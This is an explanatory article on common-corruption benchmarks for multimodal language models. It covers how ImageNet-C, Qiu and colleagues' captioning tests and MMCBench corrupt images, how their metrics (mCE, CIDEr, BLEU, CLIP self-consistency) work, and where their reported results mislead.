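# Synthetic common-corruption benchmarks for visual question answering and captioning in multimodal language models

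## What a common-corruption benchmark is and how it reached multimodal models

A common-corruption benchmark measures how much worse a computer-vision system performs when its input images are noisy, blurred, foggy, over-compressed or otherwise degraded. Its builders take the test images of an existing dataset, degrade copies of them with software at several graded strengths, keep the original labels, and run the same system on both sets. A common corruption is a change that could happen to any photograph without an attacker, and nobody tailors it to the system under test. Since about 2023 researchers have turned the method on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input and reply in text. (Papers also call them MLLMs, LMMs, LVLMs or VLMs.)

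The template for common-corruption benchmarks is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) presented in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test image classifiers. Later benchmarks borrow from its list of corruptions, its severity scale and often its code.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 object classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to its validation images, in four groups:

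| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (a camera moving fast towards an object) |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption type comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. The software generates a new fog pattern for each image because real fog varies even at a fixed density. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have a little compression damage.

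A severity level is a label for a set of parameters. Gaussian noise is the simplest case. The program scales every colour value $x_i$ of the image to lie between 0 and 1, adds a random number to it, and clips whatever falls outside that range:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \operatorname{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, c^2)$$

The standard deviation $c$ of the noise is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at levels 1 to 5, according to the adapted copy of the original code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise typically shifts a value by about 20 at level 1 and 97 at level 5. It pushes a mid-grey value of 0.5 all the way to black or white almost one time in five at level 5, but practically never at level 1.

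The formula doesn't require the values to stop at 0.38. *ConwayNet* (2026) keeps the five values and adds four more, up to 1.20. *SwordBench* (2026) omits level 5 from its tests of CLIP (a model that matches images with texts), on the grounds that the damage often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich achieved the range they wanted, from negligible to devastating, but some of the errors at the top of it may be ones that no observer could avoid.

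Hendrycks and Dietterich also set a rule that networks tested on these 15 corruptions should not be trained on them. A network trained on the same corruptions will appear more robust than it is, whereas people can cope with degradations they have never seen, such as a new Instagram filter. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), and they allowed training with other distortions. The rule is harder to apply to models trained on huge collections of web images, since many of those images are already blurred or compressed.

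### Mean corruption error

Fog and brightness do not make equally hard tests, so a plain average of error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet. With $E_{s,c}^f$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

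and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. An invented example with only two corruptions:

| Error in % at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, noise | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 250 |
| Reference, noise | 65 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 400 |
| Model, fog | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 180 |
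| Reference, fog | 42 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 250 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 180/250 = 72% for fog, and the mCE is 67.25%. The model makes fewer mistakes in fog than in noise but scores worse on fog, because the reference also does much better there.

A model can have a good mCE simply because it is more accurate on clean images. The relative mCE removes that advantage by subtracting the clean-image error from every error term in the numerator and denominator. If the clean errors are 20% for the model and 40% for the reference, the noise ratio becomes (250 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 75% and the fog ratio becomes (180 − 100)/(250 − 200) = 160%. Their mean is 117.5%, so the model now scores worse than the reference.

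This happened with real networks. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was a respectable 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%: it lost slightly more from corruption than its much weaker predecessor did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet was a gain in accuracy. (Some larger networks did better on both counts. ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2% and 80.1%.)

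### Average damage and worst-case attack

Researchers often say "robustness" when they mean resistance to adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a small change to the image that will make one particular classifier fail. A common-corruption benchmark measures something else, and the two formulas in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper show the difference. Corruption robustness is an expectation over a set of corruptions $C$:

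$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all pixel changes $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

In both formulas, $x$ is an image from the test distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is its correct label. The first is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, while the second is the result under the attack that hurts this classifier most. A corruption may be large and obvious, but an attack can be too faint for a person to notice.

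Robustness to common corruptions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks, or the reverse. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) notes that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, still made a classifier 41% less likely to change its prediction between nearly identical frames.

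The expectation over $C$ should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but ImageNet-C weights all its types and levels equally, so severe frost on the lens counts as much as a slightly dim room. It also contains no occlusion, translation or rotation. An average over ImageNet-C is a fair way to compare two models under the same conditions, but it does not predict either model's accuracy on phone photographs.

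### From class labels to written answers

Extending the benchmark from ImageNet to other kinds of picture required code that could handle images of any dimensions. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, provided this code in a library called imagecorruptions. They used it to build COCO-C, a corrupted version of the everyday scenes in the MS COCO dataset, and two similar sets. The popular image-augmentation toolkit imgaug later added a wrapper for the library that gives identical outputs. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues score a model by dividing its average performance over all corruptions and severities by its clean performance, which requires no reference network. Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, kept about half its performance, falling from an average precision of 36.3 on clean COCO images to 18.2 on corrupted ones.

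In a comparison that bears directly on multimodal models, Michaelis and colleagues gave the detector a stronger image-processing backbone, which raised the surviving share from 50.2% to as much as 56.6%. When they instead kept the backbone and used more elaborate detection stages, the share stayed at about 50%. They inferred that later stages cannot recover information lost in the first encoding.

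A multimodal language model has a similar order of stages. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of open models. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch. A connector, often a small neural network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image vectors together with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the answer so far. Corruption damages the vectors that the encoder produces, and the later stages have no access to the original picture. But the language model can also use the question and its general knowledge, which an object detector lacks, so it may answer correctly from damaged vectors. It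 may also misread one digit and base the rest of a fluent answer on that error.

How much image corruption affects a model's text output depends heavily on the task. Parikh and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on several benchmarks after applying blur at severity 5 to the images. Its score fell from 69.5 to 67.8 on illustrated science questions and from 31.4 to 12.5 on OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images.

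The benchmarks often test two tasks, visual question answering (VQA) and captioning. In VQA, a model gets an image and a question and replies in free text or picks an option. People word their answers differently, so the VQAv2 dataset includes several human answers to each question, and a model's reply scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, where $n$ is the number of annotators who gave the same answer. In captioning, the model describes the image without being given a question, and a measure such as CIDEr compares its wording with captions that people wrote.

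For VQA, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, consider mCE a poor fit, since it depends on a reference model and counts each answer as simply right or wrong. The usual alternatives start from accuracy. With $A_0$ for clean accuracy and $A_c$ for accuracy under corruption,

$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_0 - A_c, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_c}{A_0}$$

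Accuracy drops from 80% to 72% and from 40% to 32% are both 8 percentage points, but the relative drops are 10% and 20%. Neither the absolute nor the relative drop accounts for questions that a model can answer without the image. Accounting for these requires the no-image baseline, which is accuracy with the image removed, and the visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus that baseline.

### The 2023 tests of CLIP-BART

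Before suites such as MMCBench and R-Bench (both 2024) tested general-purpose multimodal assistants, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) used common corruptions to test an earlier kind of system, CLIP-BART, in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. CLIP-BART joins CLIP's image encoder, which here received 224-by-224-pixel images, to BART, a small text-generating model. It needed further training for each set of tasks, and Chen and colleagues compared the robustness of 11 ways of doing that training. They used 19 corruptions at five severities plus a blank white image, 96 variants in all, on two VQA datasets, a visual-reasoning dataset and COCO captions.

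They report the share of clean performance that a model keeps, which is 100% minus the relative drop, and the main results are for severity 5 only. On VQAv2, the method with the highest retention under image corruptions was the Single Adapter, which inserts one set of small trainable layers into the network and shares it among all the tasks. It kept 85.76% of its clean accuracy of 65.35%, or about 56.0% accuracy on corrupted images. Full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, kept only 84.86%, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 66.75%, so it was still slightly more accurate on corrupted images, at about 56.6%. The 0.9-point gap in retention is also small compared with the standard deviation across corruptions, about 5 points, so the methods look much alike on VQAv2.

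Zoom blur did the most harm. The code produces it by averaging the picture with a series of enlarged copies, up to 1.3 times the original size at severity 5. It may have been so damaging because it smears outlines away from the centre, whereas pixel noise leaves them in place.

Captioning suffered far more than question answering, with every method losing 30% or more of its CIDEr score. Results with a blank white image help to explain the difference. Given only that image, the adapted models still kept over half of their clean performance on the three datasets that came with text, and Chen and colleagues concluded that language mattered more than vision in those tasks. If accuracy with the white image serves as the no-image baseline, the real image contributed less than half of clean accuracy on VQAv2, so the Single Adapter's relative drop of about 14% was more than a quarter of that contribution.

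## Captions of corrupted images scored against human captions (Qiu and colleagues)

An image has no single correct caption. One person writes "a cat on a sofa" and another "a tabby asleep on the couch", so a benchmark needs a rule for measuring how close a model's caption comes to the human ones. The choice of rule changes how much damage a corruption appears to do. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show this in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, where they score the same captions in several ways. They first posted the paper in December 2022, with BLIP and GRIT as the main captioning models, and later extended it to LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, which connect an image encoder to a large language model.

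### The images and the score

The photographs come from the MS COCO test set, which has 5,000 images with five human captions each. Qiu and colleagues applied 17 types of change to them: the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, speckle noise, and stylisation, which repaints the photograph in the style of another picture. Stylisation is hardly a common corruption in the usual sense, because cameras don't produce it by accident, but it has the same weight in the averages as fog or JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels with the ImageNet-C parameters, which makes 85 altered versions of every image.

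Their measure of robustness, the MultiModal Impact score (MMI), is the relative drop with a caption score in place of accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also checked that people could still see that the images and captions matched. Ten volunteers each judged 5,000 random pairs in which either the image or the caption had been changed, and they accepted 99.0% as matching. This suggests the labels still hold, but it doesn't measure how well people would do at the models' task, because confirming that a caption fits a blurred photograph is easier than writing one from it.

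### BLEU and CIDEr

BLEU measures what share of the words, or of the short runs of words, in a model's caption also occur in the human captions. BLEU-1 looks at single words, and BLEU-4 combines the results for runs of one, two, three and four words. CIDEr compares the two sets of word runs as weighted lists, and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the rest of the dataset. (It isn't a percentage, and scores above 100 are normal.)

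Suppose the human caption is "a small cat sleeping on a red chair" and the model writes "a small dog sleeping on a red chair". Seven of the eight words match, so BLEU-1 is 87.5%. But the wrong word also spoils two of the seven word pairs, three of the six triples and three of the five runs of four. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four shares that survive:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 59\%$$

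The same mistake lowers one measure by 12.5% and the other by 41%. Losing "cat" would lower CIDEr more than losing "a", since nearly every caption contains "a".

### Zoom blur, glass blur and the rest

BLIP's CIDEr score on clean images is 133.3 and GRIT's is 144.0. The table gives one score for each corruption type. This is apparently the average over the five severities, which Qiu and colleagues say they report for their retrieval test. The relative drops are calculated from their scores.

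| Corruption | BLIP, CIDEr | Relative drop | GRIT, CIDEr | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 45.9 | 66% | 56.1 | 61% |
| Pixelation | 68.6 | 49% | 60.0 | 58% |
| Stylisation | 68.7 | 48% | 77.4 | 46% |
| Motion blur | 84.2 | 37% | 115.1 | 20% |
| Defocus blur | 91.8 | 31% | 120.2 | 17% |
| Snow | 95.7 | 28% | 118.1 | 18% |
| Elastic deformation | 96.8 | 27% | 110.6 | 23% |
| Contrast | 98.3 | 26% | 128.4 | 11% |
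| Gaussian noise | 100.5 | 25% | 117.4 | 18% |
| Impulse noise | 101.6 | 24% | 118.0 | 18% |
| Shot noise | 104.3 | 22% | 118.6 | 18% |
| Frost | 111.6 | 16% | 131.1 | 9% |
| Fog | 116.1 | 13% | 136.6 | 5% |
| Speckle noise | 116.5 | 13% | 128.1 | 11% |
| JPEG compression | 121.8 | 9% | 131.1 | 9% |
| Brightness | 125.8 | 6% | 138.3 | 4% |
| Glass blur | 128.1 | 4% | 140.0 | 3% |

Zoom blur was also the most harmful corruption in the CLIP-BART tests by Chen and colleagues. Here, zoom blur, pixelation and stylisation together account for 37% of BLIP's total loss across all 17 corruption types and 47% of GRIT's. A benchmark's average loss therefore depends a good deal on whether it includes those three.

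The gap between the two blurs at the ends of the table is not obvious from the images' measured quality. Qiu and colleagues compared altered images with the originals by SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images. At severity 5, glass blur scores 0.32 and 0.70, and zoom blur scores 0.36 and 0.69. They conclude that the kind of damage, and not its size, explains why some corruptions hurt more. For these two blurs the conclusion seems right. (It's less convincing for the whole set, since Gaussian noise at the same level scores 0.19 and 0.99, which is much worse than either blur.)

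One likely reason is that zoom blur spreads pixels farther than glass blur does. Glass blur shuffles pixels by a few places regardless of image size, while the smear from zoom blur grows with the image. At severity 5, zoom blur spreads an object near the edge of a 640-pixel-wide image across roughly 100 pixels. Shrinking the image before encoding it may remove most traces of glass blur, but the smear from zoom blur stays just as large relative to the objects.

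### The reported drop depends on the metric, and on a slip in the averages

The 17 CIDEr scores that Qiu and colleagues list for BLIP add up to 1,676.3, which gives an average of 98.6. They print 93.1, the result of dividing by 18, and so report an average drop of 30.1% from 133.3. Dividing by 18 would produce a 5.6% drop even for a model whose scores did not change. The averages for BLIP and GRIT on the other metrics have the same error, which adds about 4 to 5 percentage points to every drop.

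Here are BLIP's results, as printed and with the right divisor:

| Metric | Clean score | Printed mean | Printed drop | Corrected mean | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 10.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 49.9 | 16.8% | 52.8 | 11.9% |
| BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 26.4% | 30.9 | 22.0% |
| CIDEr | 133.3 | 93.1 | 30.1% | 98.6 | 26.0% |

(ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that two captions share in the same order, with gaps allowed.)

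The drop is more than twice as large by CIDEr as by BLEU-1, although both metrics score the same model's captions of the same images. The caption of a corrupted image is still a grammatical sentence, with words such as "a", "on" and "sitting" that occur in many human captions. The error is typically in the noun. In one of the paper's examples, captions describe a tabby kitten as a woman or a dog after noise, blur or pixelation. BLEU-1 counts this as one wrong word among several, while CIDEr gives that word much of the weight.

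Qiu and colleagues call CIDEr an informative metric for robustness because its scores change the most when images are corrupted. This sensitivity helps to detect damage, but BLIP's 26% drop in CIDEr doesn't show that its captions are 26% less useful. The 26% figure is meaningless without the name of the metric.

### LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2

The table of results for the newer models has no metric label. Its rows for BLIP and GRIT are identical to those models' ROUGE-L scores, so the other rows are presumably ROUGE-L too. The newer models' averages use the correct divisor, unlike those of BLIP and GRIT, so the printed drops for the two groups are not comparable.

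| Model | Clean ROUGE-L | Corrected mean under corruption | Printed drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 60.0 | 52.8 | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| GRIT | 60.7 | 55.2 | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA | 68.6 | 60.9 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.2 | 58.0 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the table as printed, the three newer models all look more robust than the two older ones. With the correction, GRIT loses less than LLaVA and BLIP-2 do, and LLaVA is close to BLIP. MiniGPT-4 may still have a small advantage, but the table contains little evidence that adding a large language model makes captions more robust. Zoom blur is also not always the worst corruption here, since BLIP-2 scores 52.1 under zoom blur and 51.5 under stylisation.

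### Why CIDEr is hard on long captions

These models raise a further problem for reference-based scoring, since assistants often answer a request for a caption with a paragraph. CIDEr measures the cosine similarity between the weighted lists of word runs. Take a simplified case in which all runs have the same weight, the human caption has $r$ of them, and the model's caption contains all $r$ plus $m$ others. The similarity is then

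$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{r+m}} = \sqrt{\frac{r}{r+m}}$$

With 10 shared runs of words and 30 extra ones, the score is 0.5. The model has included everything the person wrote, but CIDEr halves its score for the extra details, even if they are all true and the image is clean. Unusual details lower the score most because rare words have high weights. A corruption that made such a model write less could raise its score.

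The rows for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 do not confirm this argument, because they contain no CIDEr scores and the two models have the highest clean ROUGE-L of the five. Their captions in this test may have been short, or the version of ROUGE-L may have rewarded coverage and not penalized length. Multimodal language models can score well on CIDEr. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, report 126.5 for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 clean COCO images, not far below BLIP. LLaVA-1.5 could hardly have reached that score with paragraph-length captions.

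A correct detail also counts as an error when the human captions omit it. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a tool for inspecting caption errors under corruption. They describe a street scene whose human caption mentions light traffic but no car, so a plain comparison marks a model wrong for correctly mentioning a car. To fix this, they use CLIP to compare the original image with the sentence "a photo of a car" and accept the car if the similarity exceeds 0.25. This recovers some correct details but relies on CLIP being accurate. MMCBench avoids human captions by using self-consistency scores.

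### Losses that start at severity 1

Malik and colleagues wanted to protect LLaVA-1.5 against adversarial attacks, and tested common corruptions as a side question. They compared versions of the model with different image encoders. One has the ordinary CLIP encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP are variants of CLIP with some additional training on attacked images, and Robust-LLaVA uses a larger encoder that went through such training on web-scale data. For 15 corruptions they report the loss in COCO caption score between severity 1 and severity 5, as a share of the score at severity 1. Ten of the 15, rounded to whole per cent:

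| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Robust-LLaVA (ViT-G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 | 20 | 16 | 7 |
| Pixelation | 8 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Snow | 14 | 50 | 48 | 25 |
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 82 | 57 |
| Contrast | 31 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Elastic deformation | 34 | 33 | 31 | 25 |
| Gaussian noise | 34 | 56 | 49 | 28 |
| Zoom blur | 34 | 59 | 56 | 45 |
| Glass blur | 59 | 70 | 70 | 49 |

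The table is good evidence that training a model against attacks does not make it robust in general. Under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, Robust-LLaVA kept a CIDEr score of 76.6, while the CLIP version fell to 3.6. But when the severity of contrast loss rose from 1 to 5, Robust-LLaVA lost 96% of its score and the CLIP version lost 31%.

The figures are much less useful for judging how well any of these models copes with corruption, because they leave out everything a model loses between the clean image and severity 1. Take two invented models with the same clean score:

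| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | Loss from severity 1 to 5 | Loss from clean to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 90 | 81 | 10% | 32.5% |
| Model B | 120 | 115 | 92 | 20% | 23.3% |

Model B writes better captions than model A at both levels, yet it looks half as robust by this measure. Severity 1 is also already far from clean, since the ImageNet-C settings that Qiu and colleagues list for it reduce contrast to 40% and JPEG quality to 25.

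Pixelation, for example, lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by 49% on average, while the score of LLaVA with CLIP fell by only 8% between the mildest and the severest level. The table doesn't show whether LLaVA is far more robust to pixelation or whether most of its loss had already occurred by severity 1.

For glass blur the order is reversed, and the different baselines cannot explain this. It was the mildest corruption for BLIP, with an average drop of 4%, and the worst for LLaVA with CLIP, with a drop of 59%. Even if BLIP had lost nothing at the first four severity levels, its drop at severity 5 would have been only about 20%. The models may really differ this much, or the two groups may have applied the blur at different image sizes. Shuffling pixels by a few places damages a small image more than a large one.

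### One matching word

A scoring rule can also be too lenient. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has about 7 billion. He counted a caption as correct if it shared at least one content word of three or more letters with the human caption. On 2,000 clean COCO images, the small model scored 92.2% and the large one 91.0%, although the large one led by 7.8 percentage points on VQAv2 questions.

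Erol warns against taking this to mean that the captions are equally good, and expects CIDEr or a similar metric to show a larger gap. His criterion favors longer captions, the opposite of CIDEr's bias, because each additional word is another chance of a match. It would also be a poor measure of the effects of corruption. If blur led a model to describe a cat on a couch as a dog on a couch, the caption would still count as correct because "couch" matches.

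## Whether captions of corrupted images still match the original (MMCBench)

Scoring captions against human ones only works for images that people have already captioned. MMCBench compares each caption with the clean image instead. The model under test captions a corrupted copy of a picture, and CLIP measures how well that caption fits the undamaged original. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, call the result a self-consistency score and report it for 38 model versions, all from 2023 or earlier. (MMCBench also corrupts text and speech, to test systems that generate pictures, read text aloud or transcribe recordings.)

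### The 29 corruptions

Zhang and colleagues combined the ImageNet-C corruptions from the imagecorruptions library with others from imgaug. The middle column below includes the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning.

| Group | In ImageNet-C | Not in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian | |
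| Weather | snow, frost, fog | |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, spatter, saturation | gamma contrast |
| Arithmetic | | cutout, salt and pepper, coarse dropout |
| Geometric | | scaling, rotation, shear, piecewise affine distortion, jigsaw |
| Edge | | Canny |

That makes 28 types, although the paper gives the total as 29. *SwordBench* counts 19 types in ImageNet-C, including the extras, and the only one not on this list is elastic deformation, which is probably the missing type.

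Like stylisation in the tests by Qiu and colleagues, some of the additions are hardly common corruptions. Cutout and coarse dropout blank out patches of the picture, jigsaw rearranges its tiles, and Canny is an edge detector whose output looks like a line drawing. Rotation is more realistic, since people upload sideways photographs. A model can be expected to recognise a rotated dog, but not to mention the only dog in a picture if a blank patch hides it. All types have equal weight, so the ten additions make up about a third of the score. One of them, salt and pepper, is nearly the same as impulse noise.

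Results for individual corruption types appear only in a radar chart of five models, which sets the best model's score to 1 for every type. The chart therefore shows which of the five handles fog best, but not whether fog lowers scores more than noise does.

Each corruption comes in a "light" and a "heavy" version. Zhang and colleagues don't say which severity levels these are, and the levels don't appear on the front page of the code repository, sail-sg's *MMCBench*, or in the description of the published data, javyduck's *MMCBench Dataset*. The ImageNet-C scale from 1 to 5 doesn't cover the ten added corruptions, so a level on that scale wouldn't define their strength. A heavy rotation, for example, could be 20 degrees or 90. Readers could try to estimate the strengths from the corrupted pictures, which javyduck has published on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

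### Choosing the hard images

MMCBench has a "random" set and a "hard" set of 1,000 images each. Both come from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images with high predicted visual quality. For the hard set, Zhang and colleagues looked for images whose captions change a lot under corruption:

1. They took a subset of 3 million images.
2. Three small captioning models, ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base, captioned each clean image.
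3. The same three models captioned versions of the image with the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3.
4. A text encoder turned the captions into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the vectors showed how close each new caption was to the clean one.
5. The 1,000 images with the lowest average similarity became the hard set.

With $m$ for one of the three models, $c$ for one of the 15 corruptions and $e$ for the text encoder, the selection score of an image $x$ is

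$$I(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{3 \cdot 15}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}\cos\big(e(m(x)),\, e(m(c(x)))\big)$$

This assumes that the three models count equally, which the paper implies but doesn't state. If all three captioned the whole subset, they generated about 144 million captions to select one image in 3,000.

Severity 3 is a reasonable level for this purpose. In *SwordBench*'s tests of CLIP as a classifier, Gaussian noise noticeably lowered accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. At the strongest levels, captions might have changed for nearly every image, which would have made it harder to identify the images most sensitive to corruption. But the procedure includes no human check. It selects images whose captions from three particular models change under corruption, and those captions may change because the image has an odd composition or an unfamiliar subject, even when little visible content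 is lost.

### From similarities to a score out of 2,900

CLIP converts an image and a text into vectors of the same kind, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. Let $v$ be CLIP's image encoder, $t$ its text encoder and $m$ the model under test. The score on a set of 1,000 images $x_i$ is

$$S = 100\sum_{c=1}^{29}\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos\big(v(x_i),\, t(m(c(x_i)))\big)$$

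If every cosine were 1, the score would be 2,900. Each model gets four scores, one for each combination of image set (hard or random) and corruption level (heavy or light), and Zhang and colleagues rank the models by their average score.

CogVLM, the winner, scored 815, 887, 841 and 886, an average of 857.25. Dividing by 2,900 converts this back to a mean cosine similarity of about 0.296.

A cosine of 1 is not a realistic target, so a mean near 0.3 should not be read as 30% of full marks. CLIP's training rewards it for placing an image closer to its own text than to other texts, which doesn't require the two vectors to point in the same direction. In *VisMoDAI*, for instance, Wang and colleagues accepted "a photo of a car" as true of an image if the similarity was at least 0.25. Zhang and colleagues give no score for captions of clean images, which would show the practical maximum, but it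 can be roughly estimated from their other results. The highest of the 152 scores in the image-to-text table is CogVLM's 887, a mean of 0.306. In the reverse task, where the same CLIP model compared original captions with generated pictures, the best mean was 0.314. If good captions of clean images score only a little higher than that, a realistic maximum is around 900 to 950, and CogVLM is already close to it.

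The bottom of the scale is equally uncertain because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what a caption of an unrelated image would score. The lowest score in the table is 357, a mean of 0.123.

Using CLIP as the judge has two advantages here. It scores each caption against only the clean image, so the corruption can't impair CLIP's own image recognition. Unlike CIDEr, it can also reward true details that no human caption mentions. But its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, roughly 50 to 60 English words. The instruction for the multimodal language models was "Describe this image as detailed as possible," so many of their answers must have been longer than that. The paper doesn't mention how these were handled, but the usual practice is to cut off the rest. In that case, an error in the third sentence of a description would often not have affected the score.

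### The ranking

These are 16 of the 38 rows:

| Model | Language model | Average | Random, light | Random, heavy | Hard, light | Hard, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | Vicuna 7B | 857.25 | 886 | 841 | 887 | 815 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 7B | 815.75 | 848 | 799 | 856 | 760 |
| ShareGPT4V | Vicuna 7B | 804.50 | 853 | 798 | 843 | 724 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 13B | 796.25 | 825 | 777 | 839 | 744 |
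| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B | 794.50 | 827 | 788 | 827 | 736 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 7B | 787.50 | 820 | 781 | 821 | 728 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT 2.7B | 781.25 | 840 | 791 | 790 | 704 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen 7B | 754.00 | 844 | 738 | 803 | 631 |
| GIT Large | none | 678.25 | 753 | 696 | 683 | 581 |
| BLIP Large | none | 677.50 | 774 | 692 | 686 | 558 |
| BLIP Base | none | 602.75 | 735 | 645 | 563 | 468 |
| GIT Base | none | 585.50 | 698 | 630 | 546 | 468 |
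| Multimodal-GPT | LLaMA 7B | 552.00 | 575 | 547 | 573 | 513 |
| OpenFlamingo | MPT 7B | 488.25 | 505 | 477 | 494 | 477 |
| ViT-GPT2 | GPT-2 | 452.50 | 551 | 503 | 399 | 357 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LLaMA2 7B | 441.75 | 498 | 468 | 426 | 375 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with a large language model consistently outperform those without one, and that the language model adds resilience to corruption. "Consistently" is too strong. The top 25 places do all go to models with a large language model, but seven others with one score below both GIT Large and BLIP Large. (ViT-GPT2 isn't among the seven, since GPT-2 is a small, early language model.)

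The claim about resilience has even less support. CogVLM and BLIP Base differ in their image encoders, training data and size as well as in their language models. Only the multimodal language models were asked for a detailed description. A detailed caption may match the image better than a short one whether or not the image is corrupted, so we can't tell from the table whether a model resists corruption or just writes better captions.

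The finding about size is easier to accept, because it compares versions of the same system. Four systems appear with both a 7B and a 13B language model from the same family:

| System | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 815.75 | 796.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna) | 787.50 | 794.50 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 778.75 | 786.50 |
| LLaVA (LLaMA2) | 754.00 | 769.00 |

The largest of these gaps, 19.5 points, corresponds to a difference of less than 0.007 in mean similarity. Michaelis and colleagues saw much the same with the later stages of object detectors, though MMCBench wasn't designed to test this.

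A single score can move a model several places in the ranking. The InstructBLIP version with the language model Flan-T5 XL falls from 834 to 608 on the hard images when the corruption goes from light to heavy, while the other three InstructBLIP versions lose 90 to 96 points. On the random images it loses 46 points, much like the others. The 608 may reflect a real failure on the hard images or an error in the run or the table. Without that score, the model would not be in 20th place.

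### No score for clean images

The table has no column for clean images, so it doesn't show how much each model lost to corruption. The nearest substitute is the drop from light to heavy corruption on the random set. CogVLM fell 45 points, from 886 to 841 (5.1%), and BLIP Base fell 90 points, from 735 to 645 (12.2%), so BLIP Base seems more sensitive to stronger corruption. But most of CogVLM's 196-point lead under heavy corruption was already present under light corruption, where it led by 151 points. Some or all of those 151 points may have been there before any corruption.

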